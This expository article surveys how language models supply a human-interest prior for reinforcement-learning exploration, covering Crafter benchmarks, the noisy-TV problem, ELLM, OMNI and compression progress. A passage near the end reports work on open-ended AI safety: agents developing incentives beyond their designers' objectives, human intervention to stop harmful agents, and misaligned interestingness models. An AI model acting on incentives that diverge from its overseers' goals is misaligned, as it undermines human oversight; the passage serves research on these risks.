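# Using language models' sense of human interest to guide exploration, and what it rules out

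## Why learning agents need help choosing what to explore

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Exploration means trying things whose results the agent can't yet predict. A large environment contains far more things to try than the agent has time for, so every exploration method needs a way to choose among them. Since 2023, several research groups have used language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of human writing, for part of that choice. They use the language model to estimate which goals a person would find sensible or interesting, and train the agent on those.

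Much of this work uses a game called Crafter. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced it as a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. An agent that starts in Crafter with no instructions sees a small picture of the cells around it and its inventory. At every step it picks one of 17 actions, such as moving left, sleeping, placing a table or making a wood pickaxe. Its policy is the rule that turns what it sees into an action, and it learns by changing this policy. A goal is an outcome for the agent to bring about, such as collecting a piece of coal, and this agent has none. It has to eat, drink and sleep to stay alive, and more zombies appear at night. When its health reaches zero, the episode ends and another begins in a newly generated world, so memorising a route doesn't help.

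### Crafter's achievement tree

Crafter tracks 22 achievements. Some are largely independent, like drinking water or eating a cow. Others form a tree, in which one makes the next possible. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which is made from wood, coal and iron with a table and a furnace nearby. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) explains that collecting the iron requires a stone pickaxe, which is made from wood and stone. Collecting the stone requires a wood pickaxe, which takes a table and more wood. Each of these intermediate results is a stepping stone, meaning a result that makes a later one reachable, whether or not it looks useful at the time.

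The game can pay the agent for progress: one point the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, plus or minus a tenth of a point for each unit of health it regains or loses. Hafner also defined a second benchmark that withholds this reward, which is the situation of the agent without instructions. Both use the same score,

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right)-1,$$

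where $s_i$ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement $i$. The logarithm favours breadth. Going from never finding a diamond to finding one in 1% of episodes adds about thirteen times as much to the sum as going from 90% to 95% on wood.

### Why random action fails

The simplest way to explore is to act at random, which works for easy achievements. Hafner's random agent picked up a sapling in half of its episodes and collected wood in about a quarter. It placed a table in 4.4% and made a wood pickaxe in 0.3%, and its success rate for collecting stone, the next step, rounds to zero. The odds shrink with each required step because the probabilities multiply. With 17 actions to choose from, a particular sequence of five comes up by chance about once in 1.4 million tries. Many different sequences lead to a pickaxe, but each added step still makes success less likely.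 If an agent never reaches a reward, it has nothing to learn from.

Rewarding success does not help an agent that never succeeds. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. The agent that relied on this reward alone did not find the goal in any of their trials.

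### Rewards for novelty and surprise

The usual remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the designer adds to make the agent explore and which is separate from the reward for the final task. The agent then maximises a sum,

$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i},$$

in which $r_t^{e}$ is the task reward at step $t$, $r_t^{i}$ is the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ sets the weight between them. For the agent without instructions, $r_t^{e}$ is always zero.

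One family of intrinsic rewards is based on novelty. The simplest version counts the agent's visits to each situation and gives a smaller reward each time it returns. Counting fails when situations are images, because images hardly ever repeat exactly. Random Network Distillation (RND) avoids this problem by using two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each image into a list of numbers. The second is trained to predict those numbers, and its error is large on images unlike those it has trained on, so the error can be used as a measure of novelty.

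The other family rewards the agent for surprise. The agent trains a model $f$ to predict what will follow from an action, and its reward is the squared error of the prediction, $\|f(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\|^2$, where $x_t$ is what it sees, $a_t$ is what it does, and $\phi$ is a numerical summary of what it sees next. As the model improves, familiar places stop yielding reward and the agent moves on. With this reward added, Burda and colleagues' agent typically learned to reach the goal in the maze every time. On Atari, with no game reward, their best version beat random play in 75% of the games. It also tended to avoid dying, because death sent it back to the start, which it could already predict.

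Burda and colleagues suspect that the curious agent did well partly because game designers tend to lay out their games so that finding something new also earns points. That seems right, and it means human taste was already built into the environment. In games where the score had little to do with novelty, the curious agent sometimes did worse than the random one.

Exploration is harder in Crafter. The table shows the chain of steps that leads to the diamond. Plan2Explore plans towards the situations it predicts will improve its model the most. It is built on the learning algorithm DreamerV2, which Hafner also trained with the game's own reward. Each program had one million steps, while the human experts had instructions and several hours of practice.

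| Share of episodes (%) | Random | RND | Plan2Explore | DreamerV2 with game reward | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 24.4 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 92.7 | 100 |
| Place table | 4.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 85.7 | 100 |
| Make wood pickaxe | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 59.6 | 100 |
| Collect stone | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 42.7 | 100 |
| Make stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 78 |
| Place furnace | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 32 |
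| Collect iron | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53 |
| Make iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26 |
| Collect diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12 |
| Overall score | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 10.0 | 50.5 |

Intrinsic rewards get the agent one or two links further than chance. The comparison between Plan2Explore and DreamerV2 is more informative, because they use the same algorithm and settings and differ mainly in the reward. Plan2Explore scores 2.1, while DreamerV2, which earns points for a list of 22 things that a person thought worth doing, scores 10.0. These figures date from 2021, and agents have since improved both with and without the task reward. In *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025), an agent trained on the game's reward for ten million steps reached 58.1%, above the human experts. Without any task reward, the method in *Temporal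 Representations for Exploration* (2026) unlocked more achievements than RND and two other standard methods in Craftax-Classic, a faster version of the game.

### The noisy TV

Rewarding an agent for surprise has a well-known defect. If a maze contains a television that changes to a random channel whenever the agent presses a button, the agent cannot predict the next picture, so every press earns a reward and the agent has no reason to leave. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) explains this by separating the causes of prediction error. Error from having seen too few examples is a good guide to what the agent should look at, but error from chance never goes away, so a coin flip would hold the agent's attention as well as the television does.

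Burda and colleagues built the television into their maze. Learning slowed drastically, though in long runs the agents sometimes ended up reaching the goal consistently. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid world where, in one half, each visit produces 200 new random bits. The best possible prediction for each bit is one half, so the total error can never fall below $\sqrt{200}\times 0.5\approx 7.07$, however long the agent trains. In the other half of the grid, the error can fall towards zero. An agent rewarded according to the size of its error will therefore come to prefer the random half, where there is nothing to learn.

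The oldest remedy is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error, not for the size of the error. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and this remedy to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. Static never becomes more predictable, so it brings no reward. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested a modern version in a small driving task, with an extra action that replaces what the agent sees with random numbers. Noise cut the share of situations their agent visited from 76.5% to 67.0%. For an agent rewarded for prediction error on features it can control, the share fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. Without noise, however, several rival methods visited more situations than theirs, and Hou and colleagues still call robust exploration around noisy TVs an open problem.

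### Endless furniture, and goals that are too easy to find

Even an agent that ignored noise and attended only to things it could control and learn about could still waste its time. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that works through every unique arrangement of the furniture. Ten objects in ten places can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, none of which is noise and each of which is new the first time.

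Du and colleagues point out that most sequences of actions make a humanoid robot fall over and very few make it walk, so it is more useful to explore outcomes than movements. In goal-based exploration, the agent picks a goal, tries to achieve it, and gets a reward when it does. The designer has to supply a way of choosing goals and a test for whether the agent has reached one.

How much an agent achieves depends largely on whether it knows which goals are worth attempting. Du and colleagues changed Crafter so that the agent acts by pairing a verb with a noun, which lets it attempt nonsense such as drinking a tree. They rewarded one agent for any verb-noun goal that was new in that episode, and another only for new goals on a list of sensible ones. The first unlocked fewer than three achievements per episode and the second about nine.

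A designer who cannot write such a list might use the agent's own results to choose tasks. Learning progress is how fast the agent's success rate on a task is changing. It is near zero on tasks the agent has mastered and on tasks far beyond it, and high on tasks it is starting to learn, so practising wherever progress is highest keeps the agent at the edge of its ability. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is not enough. Its agent could get stuck rearranging silverware, and its Crafter experiments included distracting tasks such as "collect N wood", for every N from two to ten. At first the agent often fails to collect six pieces, and its improvement with practice counts as learning progress. The same can then happen with seven. Each variation is learnable, and success rates alone don't show that collecting a seventh piece of wood teaches the agent almost nothing.

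### Putting human interests in

People seem to have less of this trouble. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), 24 adults and 26 children played a slightly easier version of Crafter for up to 20 minutes, with a tutorial on the buttons but no stated objective. The adults explored better than agents trained on two kinds of intrinsic reward, by all five of the study's measures, and the agents needed over 100 times as many interactions to reach similar performance. Over half of the adults had played Minecraft, so they started with relevant knowledge, and agents need help choosing what to explore partly because they lack such knowledge. Naming goals may also help. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who mentioned goals more often unlocked more achievements, though the sample is too small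 to be conclusive.

People have a sense of what things are for. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that has to open a locked door and comes across a key. A person would pick up the key at once, but the agent must find out by trial that it matters. A human-interest prior is a built-in preference for goals that people would find sensible, useful or interesting. (In statistics, a "prior" is what a learner assumes before seeing any evidence.) Crafter's reward is such a prior, written by hand. Language models offer a way to get one without writing it, because they learn from internet text in which people often mention what they need, enjoy and find dull.

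A language model can supply the prior at four places in an agent's training.

- It can propose goals. In ELLM, the method of Du and colleagues, the language model reads a description of the agent's situation and suggests what to do next.
- It can sort tasks. OMNI asks a language model which of the tasks the agent could learn are interesting and which are boring. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) takes up the same job with 256 goals in Craftax, asking which are feasible and which would open up others.
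- It can compare events. In Motif the language model reads pairs of short messages from a game and picks the one it prefers, and a reward function learns from these choices.
- It can choose which past situation to return to. Lu, Hu and Clune (2024), in *Intelligent Go-Explore*, keep an archive of situations the agent has reached and let the model pick the most promising one to start from again.

All four systems favour typical human goals by design, so this preference is not a flaw in itself. But it can also steer agents away from goals that people have never thought of. When Hafner trained DreamerV2 on the game's reward for 50 million steps, it learned to block skeletons' arrows with stones and to dig through walls to surprise the skeletons from the side. None of the game's achievements requires either behaviour. A method rules out a goal if it never rewards or samples it, and makes the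 goal rare if it does so with a small probability. Much of what a human-interest prior rules out or makes rare is not worth pursuing, but some of it may be a stepping stone that nobody would have recognised.

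## Deciding whether exploration should follow human interests

A designer who builds in a human-interest prior gives up some possible discoveries for faster exploration. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much faster a learner explores when it knows what things are for. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured this in people by taking that knowledge away.

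### What familiar meanings are worth

Dubey and colleagues built a platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and a monster. They then redrew the objects without changing the layout, the reward or the shortest route. In one version, every object became a plain coloured block. Another version reversed the objects' meanings, so that the monster and spikes looked like coins and ice cream, the ladders looked like fire, and the key and door looked like spikes and enemies. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

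| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Meanings reversed | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All visual clues about objects removed | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

With the original pictures, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 did. So people used the pictures to work out the goal as well as to stay alive. In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses, compared with about 4 million for a curiosity-driven agent. Redrawing that game without familiar meanings doubled the time people took but made little difference to the agent, which didn't know those meanings in the first place.

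The 20 minutes in the last row overstates how much time a language model could save. Hiding which blocks were objects slowed people more than hiding what the objects meant, and an agent could learn to pick out distinct objects with a vision system and no language. The rise from 1.8 to 4.3 minutes is a better estimate of how much time knowing the meanings alone saves. In the third row, people took longer with reversed meanings than with none, so a prior that doesn't fit the environment can be worse than no prior.

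### Why not write the preference down

Zhang and colleagues argue that attempts to write a preference for exploration as a formula keep failing in the same way. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A reward for novelty encourages endless trivial variations, like the furniture arrangements, and a reward for a particular kind of surprise may keep the agent in one narrow part of its world. People can often recognise an interesting task without being able to define one, so Zhang and colleagues leave the judgement to a language model.

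But a language model's judgement is also a measure, and Zhang and colleagues concede that any model will show flaws once a system optimises against it, for instance if someone trains a task generator to produce whatever the model rates as interesting. They propose to keep correcting the model with new human judgements. In OMNI's Crafter experiments, the model faced little of this pressure because it only sorted a fixed list of tasks that the agent couldn't change. The experiments' success therefore doesn't show that the model's judgement would stay reliable in a system that invents tasks to get high ratings from it.

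### Learning goals from a culture

In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (2022), Colas, Karch and colleagues arrive at a similar proposal from developmental psychology. They study autotelic agents, which set their own goals. These agents often choose goals from effects they have already experienced, such as making the scene match an earlier image, and this limits what they can achieve.

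Children get further because other people help them, an idea Colas and colleagues take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. A parent suggests a plan or points out what matters, and the child later does the same for itself, first aloud and then silently. Language also lets a learner combine familiar words into a goal it has never seen anyone reach. For example, the agent IMAGINE invented goals by recombining descriptions of earlier ones, and its exploration became more focused on interacting with objects.

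Culture matters most for goals that one learner could never find or test alone. People work on fusion reactors they may not live to see, and no individual has time to try every project of that size. People learn from their culture which goals have turned out to be feasible or valuable, so each person benefits from a whole population's exploration. Culture also provides rewards along the way, such as school grades. Colas and colleagues regard language models as imperfect models of human culture that could give an agent the same kind of guidance.

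This is an argument by analogy, and how children learn doesn't settle how a program should. Colas and colleagues also describe how culture can hold learners back, as when cultural support for an Earth-centred universe delayed acceptance of the Sun-centred one. They want agents to test a language model's output and revise the model based on experience. ELLM and OMNI don't do this; they train the agent but leave the language model unchanged.

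### Control and creativity

There is also a safety argument for keeping exploration close to human goals in open-ended learning, which is training meant to keep producing new skills or tasks without a fixed final goal. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that such a system can go wrong at more than one point. The experimenter has an ideal objective, which includes not causing harm. The algorithm has explicit incentives, meaning what it actually rewards. If it produces agents that can learn, those agents develop incentives of their own.

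Evolution is their main example. It explicitly rewards survival and reproduction, not intelligence, yet it produced human beings. People have desires that once led to reproduction, but they now use birth control. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer rewards the result they want. Designing an open-ended system is more like regulating an economy, where the effects of changing a rule are much harder to predict.

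Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, including discoveries that make biological weapons easier to build. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists may work on and whom they may tell, which prevents some harm but probably also most of the progress. A human-interest prior falls between these, since it influences where the system looks without determining what it finds.

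Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using human input. People could select among the agents, change the incentives during training, or intervene to stop a harmful agent, and a learned model of human preferences might make this practical. They also think the safety of very capable agents may depend on whether they have values similar to ours, or at least respect our moral worth, but they offer few confident recommendations. They even see some good in agents that outgrow their incentives, because much of what people value, such as justice and love, would disappear if everyone cared only about reproducing. Their paper gives reasons to study human guidance but no evidence that it makes these systems safe.

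Exploration that follows human interests should also be easier to oversee, because it pursues goals that people recognise. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that people can't supervise a system unless they understand at least part of what it produces.

A discovery can be interesting without being safe, as a new poison could be. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, warn that a model of interestingness may itself be misaligned with human values. They also note that safety checks go out of date because the system keeps producing things less and less like the ones people checked.

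Sheth and colleagues also claim that no open-ended system can maximize speed, novelty and safety at once. Their main example is OpenClaw, an AI agent whose users share add-on skills. Within 60 days of its launch there were more than 5,400 skills, and an audit of the collection found 512 vulnerabilities. One case can't show that the trade-off is unavoidable, but their practical advice doesn't depend on that claim. They would allow more freedom in art and games than in robotics and science, where failures can be severe.

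### What human examples can hold back

The main objection to following human interests is that people don't know everything worth finding. David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that learning from human data can make a program competent at many things but can't take it far beyond what people already understand. Theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet can't be in the data. Silver and Sutton expect agents to get further by learning mostly from the results of their own actions.

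The best-known evidence comes from the board game Go. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from expert human games and then by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. After 40 days, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a much stronger program that had also started from human games. The same team trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. This network predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

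In this case human examples did hold the program back, but they were examples of how to play. People still chose AlphaGo Zero's goal, which was to win at Go, and invented the rules that determine exactly who has won. ELLM and OMNI use human judgement to choose the goals and leave the agent to work out its own movements. An agent in a household or in Crafter has no equivalent of winning, so the result in Go doesn't show that such an agent could choose what to attempt without help.

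Dubey and colleagues ran a small experiment that bears more directly on the choice of goals. They made a simple game with a robot, a princess, and rewards hidden in the empty space around them. The 30 people who played it assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The researchers designed the game to mislead people, so the result doesn't measure how often this happens in practice, but it shows how a sensible guess about the goal can stop a player from finding something better.

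### Defining interest without people

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, raise a different objection to OMNI, which they say amounts to asking what a human would want to learn next. A program knows different things and learns differently from a person, so it may gain most from something no person would choose. OMNI partly addresses this by also taking the agent's own learning progress into account, but the language model can still reject a task that would have taught the agent a lot.

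Their alternative is based on compression progress, an idea that Schmidhuber has developed since the 2000s. A learner compresses its experience when it finds a shorter description from which it could reconstruct everything exactly. The description has two parts, a model $M$ and whatever the learner must add to recover the data $D$ from the model. If learning changes the model from $M$ to $M'$, the progress is the number of bits saved,

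$$\big[L(M)+L(D\mid M)\big]-\big[L(M')+L(D\mid M')\big],$$

where $L$ stands for length in bits. A thousand coin flips take about a thousand bits to record, however long the learner studies them. The digits of pi look just as irregular, but a short program generates them, so a learner that discovers the program saves a great deal. After that, more digits of pi bring no further progress and the learner should lose interest.

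In principle, this deals with both noisy televisions and endless rearrangements of furniture. Static is like the coin flips. Once a learner knows that ten objects can go in ten places in any order, recording each new arrangement takes about 22 bits but doesn't improve the learner's model.

The difficulty is that the learner finds out how much progress it has made only after doing the work, while an explorer has to choose beforehand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask whether past progress predicts future progress. Let $K^r(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces the data $x$ within $r$ steps. As $r$ grows, more programs have time to finish, so this length either stays the same or drops, and each drop represents a discovery. Suppose that there has been no drop for some time. They prove that the chance of another one is roughly

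$$P(\text{another drop})\approx 2^{-g},$$

where $g$ is the gap since the last drop, which they measure in bits of model complexity. (The exact result has a small correction in the exponent.) Each additional bit without a discovery about halves the chance of making another. The size and number of earlier discoveries hardly matter, whereas methods based on learning progress usually favour the tasks where the agent's recent improvement was largest. A designer could take from this the simple rule of returning to whatever produced progress most recently.

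Herrmann and Schmidhuber checked the pattern by running every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, including 2.3 billion programs in one system. The longer the gap, the less progress remained on average. None of these experiments involved an agent exploring a world, and the theory uses running times that no physical computer could reach, so the rate of halving shouldn't be taken literally.

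The result also depends on which data the learner expects to meet. The formula holds if the learner considers short strings, or strings that short programs can produce, more likely. If it instead expects data that programs can produce quickly, the theoretical chance of another discovery is close to zero. So even a definition of interest that leaves people out needs some assumption about the world. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that a mature system would base this assumption on experience, for example by expecting more from a mathematical proof than from noise. A language model might be a source of such expectations.

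Compression progress also doesn't measure usefulness. Herrmann and Schmidhuber mention that the Mandelbrot set, a shape that reveals new patterns at every scale, may offer almost endless discoveries. A household robot that studied it all day would make compression progress but wouldn't do any housework.

### Interesting to whom

Hughes and colleagues make the observer part of the definition. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as designs, theorems or trained agents, and an observer tries to predict what will come next. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the error that the observer makes about artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The series is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ with

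$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

This means that an observer who stopped learning would always meet something harder to predict. The series is learnable if seeing more of it always helps, so that whenever $t<t'<T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable. Television static stops being novel once the observer has learned how random it is. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help to predict the next one.

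Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, and an alien that knows all about aircraft finds nothing new in them, but an engineering student finds them both new and learnable. Interest enters the definition because the observer also decides which errors count. Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo open-ended for people because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from. They think this was largely because people had invented the game.

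Whether exploration should follow human interests therefore depends on whom the exploration is for. Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers because they want systems whose products people can use and oversee. They suggest guiding the system with a built-in stand-in for the human observer, and they cite OMNI and Motif as early signs that a language model can fill this role. This makes sense if the results are for people, but there is less reason for people to find each step interesting if the agent only has to do well on a predefined score.

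### When the prior should help

Du and colleagues say that a useful intrinsic reward should be easier to earn than the reward for the real task, and that behaviour that earns it should also do well on the task. They expect ELLM to help where an agent could do many things but few are plausibly useful. They expect it to help less where there is little room to choose goals, where common sense is irrelevant or hard to put into words (as in fine manipulation), or where text is not a natural way to describe the situation. The first and third rows of the table come from these conditions, and the others from the evidence above.

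| Question about the problem | The prior should help if | It may not help, or may do harm, if |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the possible behaviours are useful? | Very few out of a great many | Most of them are, or there are few to choose from |
| Do things work as their names suggest? | Keys open doors and food restores health | The names mislead, or the rules are unlike everyday life |
| Can words describe the situation and the goal? | The goal is to put a vase on a table | The goal is to hold the vase with the right pressure |
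| Who will use the results? | People, who must also understand them | Nobody needs to, because an exact score decides |
| Where is the reward likely to be? | Among things that people already value | Where people would not think of looking |

For some problems, there are reasons both to follow human interests and to depart from them. Mathematics has far more possible theorems than anyone could want, and Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system might get stuck on obscure ones. But the theorem a mathematician most hopes for may be one that nobody would have thought to try. For problems like this, the prior should make unusual goals rare without ruling them out.

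A designer who is still unsure can run a small trial adapted from Dubey and colleagues' method. One agent trains with the language model reading the real names of things. A second trains the same way, except that made-up words replace the names, so a key becomes a "dax". If the first agent learns no faster than the second, the meanings aren't helping, and if it learns more slowly, they are misleading it. The trial should also include an agent that acts at random, because a random agent was the one that found the hidden rewards in the game with the princess.

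## Having the model propose goals: ELLM

ELLM, short for Exploring with LLMs (large language models), is the most direct way to give an agent a human-interest prior. It prompts a language model to suggest what the agent should do next, then rewards the agent for doing it. Du and colleagues designed it for pretraining, before the agent has a task. The skills the agent learns by practising these suggestions may help with a later task.

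Du and colleagues wanted the suggested goals to be diverse, so that some would resemble the later task. The goals should also respect common sense, which favours chopping a tree over drinking it, and fit the context, so that chopping a tree comes up only when a tree is in view. To meet the last condition, the language model needs information about the agent's surroundings, so ELLM has to describe each scene to it in words.

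### One step of the algorithm

At each time step, ELLM does the following:

1. It captions the scene. A captioner is the component that turns what the agent sees or does into text the language model can read. In Crafter, the caption lists the kinds of object in view, the object in front of the agent, the inventory, and any need such as hunger.
2. It asks for goals. The prompt contains the caption, the verbs the agent can use, two worked examples, and the question "What do you do?" The language model replies with a short list, such as "chop tree" and "attack cow".
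3. It drops any goal that the agent has already achieved in the same episode.
4. The agent acts.
5. A second captioner describes what the agent just did, for example "chop tree".
6. A smaller language model, SentenceBERT, turns this caption and each remaining goal into vectors, which are lists of numbers that capture meaning. ELLM compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.
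7. If the best match is above a threshold, the agent receives the similarity as its reward. Otherwise it receives nothing.

In symbols, let $c_t$ be the caption of the agent's action at step $t$, let $g_t^1,\dots,g_t^k$ be the remaining goals, and let $E$ be the function that turns a sentence into a vector. The best match is

$$\Delta_t^{\max}=\max_{j=1,\dots,k}\ \frac{E(c_t)\cdot E(g_t^{j})}{\lVert E(c_t)\rVert\,\lVert E(g_t^{j})\rVert},$$

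and the intrinsic reward, with threshold $T$, is

$$r_t^{i}=\begin{cases}\Delta_t^{\max} & \text{if } \Delta_t^{\max}>T,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the agent is facing a tree, with water and a cow nearby. The language model suggests "drink water", "chop tree" and "attack cow". The agent drank earlier in the episode, so ELLM drops "drink water". The table shows the reward for three possible actions, using similarity scores and a threshold of 0.9, both invented.

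| Agent's action | Similarity to "chop tree" | Similarity to "attack cow" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chop tree | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Attack tree | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Move left | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Once the agent has chopped the tree, it gets no reward for chopping another until the next episode. If the language model had written "cut down the tree", the similarity to the caption "chop tree" might be only 0.85, below the threshold, and the agent would get nothing for doing what the model suggested. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would solve this, but then the agent would also be rewarded for attacking the tree.

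### Choices in the design

The language model can either write its own list of goals or answer yes or no to goals that the designer lists. With an open-ended list, nobody has to think of the goals in advance, which suits a world where the designer doesn't know everything the agent might do. But the model may suggest things the game doesn't allow, such as building a house in Crafter. With yes/no questions, ELLM accepts a goal if the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". The agent can then in principle be tested on every accepted goal, and the program can store each answer and reuse it. Du and colleagues also mention yes/no questions as a way to keep harmful suggestions out. But this version can't suggest a goal that the designer left off the list.

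Another choice is whether the agent sees the goals. If it does, it has to learn what the words mean and how they relate to the reward, which takes time, but a person can later give it instructions. Otherwise, it has to work out from the situation what is likely to earn a reward. In Crafter, seeing the goals made no significant difference during pretraining, perhaps because the agent can guess most of them from the scene. For example, if there is a tree in front of it, chopping the tree is probably one of the goals. Seeing the goals did help on later tasks, as described below.

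The designer also needs a source of captions. In a simulator, a hand-coded captioner can read the objects and actions directly from the program's internal state, with no extra work and without errors. A robot in a real house has no such access, so Du and colleagues also trained a captioner for the agent's actions, using 847 descriptions written by people and 900 synthetic ones. Because people's wording varies more than a template's, the researchers lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5.

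The learned captioner caused both missed and false rewards. When the agent had earned a reward, it failed to receive it 11% of the time on average. When it chopped grass, it never received the reward, because people had described the result (collecting a sapling) rather than the action. False rewards were more of a problem. When the agent chopped a tree, it often also received the reward for chopping grass, since the two phrases share a word. ELLM still performed fairly well with the learned captioner, though worse than with the exact one. Du and colleagues warn that in some environments, training a captioner may take more work than writing a reward by hand.

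### What the agent learned in Crafter

Crafter normally has a single "do" action, which means "attack" in front of a zombie and "eat" in front of a plant. Du and colleagues thought this gave the agent too much help, so they had it choose among 260 verb-noun actions. They also made the game slightly easier by strengthening the agent's attacks and halving the wood needed for a table. Without these two changes, the methods ranked in the same order.

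ELLM used Codex, an OpenAI language model from 2021, to suggest goals. Over five training runs, its agents came to unlock about six achievements per episode. Of the two agents from the first section, the one with the hand-written list of sensible goals, which Du and colleagues call the oracle, unlocked about nine, and the one that sought any new goal unlocked fewer than three. RND also stayed below three, as did APT, which looks for situations unlike those it remembers. All of the agents could read captions of the scene, so ELLM's lead over the last three didn't come from having text to read.

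Du and colleagues then checked the quality of the goals by sorting both those that Codex suggested and those that earned the agent a reward.

| Kind of goal | Example | Share of suggested goals | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Chop tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Against common sense | Mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Wrong for the situation | Make a table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
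| Impossible in the game | Place lava | 5.0% | 0% |

Almost two-thirds of the suggestions were good, yet nearly a third of the rewards went to nonsense. The last two columns differ because a suggestion earns a reward only if the agent carries it out. The agent can't place lava, and it can rarely do things that don't fit the situation, so those suggestions almost disappear from the last column. Nonsense remains because the experiment only required the agent to try the action in front of the right object, so "mining" grass counted even though nothing happened.

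This doesn't explain the whole increase. If the agent had carried out good and nonsensical suggestions equally often, nonsensical ones would have made up about 20% of the rewards, since $16.4/(16.4+64.9)\approx 0.20$. The actual share was 32.4%, probably because nonsensical suggestions are easier to carry out. Mining grass takes only a patch of grass, whereas placing a table requires the agent to collect wood first. To find out what an agent will learn from a language model's suggestions, the designer therefore has to check both the suggestions and which of them earn rewards.

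An omission can do more harm than a nonsensical suggestion, because the agent never earns a reward for a goal the model leaves out. Codex, for example, never suggested making a wood pickaxe.

### Why each goal counts only once per episode

ELLM depends on the rule that drops achieved goals. When Du and colleagues removed it, so that the agent could earn the same reward more than once, the agent learned to repeat a few easy goals and stopped exploring. The suggestions were as sensible as before, but chopping a nearby tree is always sensible, and it is much easier than later achievements.

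Liu, Huan and colleagues (2024), in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, found the same with DLLM, their method based on ELLM. Its performance in Crafter fell significantly when the agent could be rewarded for the same goal more than once in an episode. They also found that rewarding each goal only once per episode isn't enough over a long training run, because in ELLM the agent gets the same reward for chopping the first tree of an episode in the thousandth episode as in the first. DLLM instead uses RND on the text of the goals, so the reward for a goal shrinks as the goal becomes familiar. When Liu and colleagues kept the rewards constant, the agent did slightly better early on and much worse later.

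### Tidying a house

Du and colleagues' other test used Housekeep, a simulated house in which a robot has to put misplaced objects where they belong. Unlike the Crafter agent, the robot acts through small movements such as stepping forward, turning, looking up or down, and picking up or placing an object. The robot isn't told where things go, and the correct places come from a survey of where many people would put each object. The experiment used four one-room scenes with five misplaced objects each.

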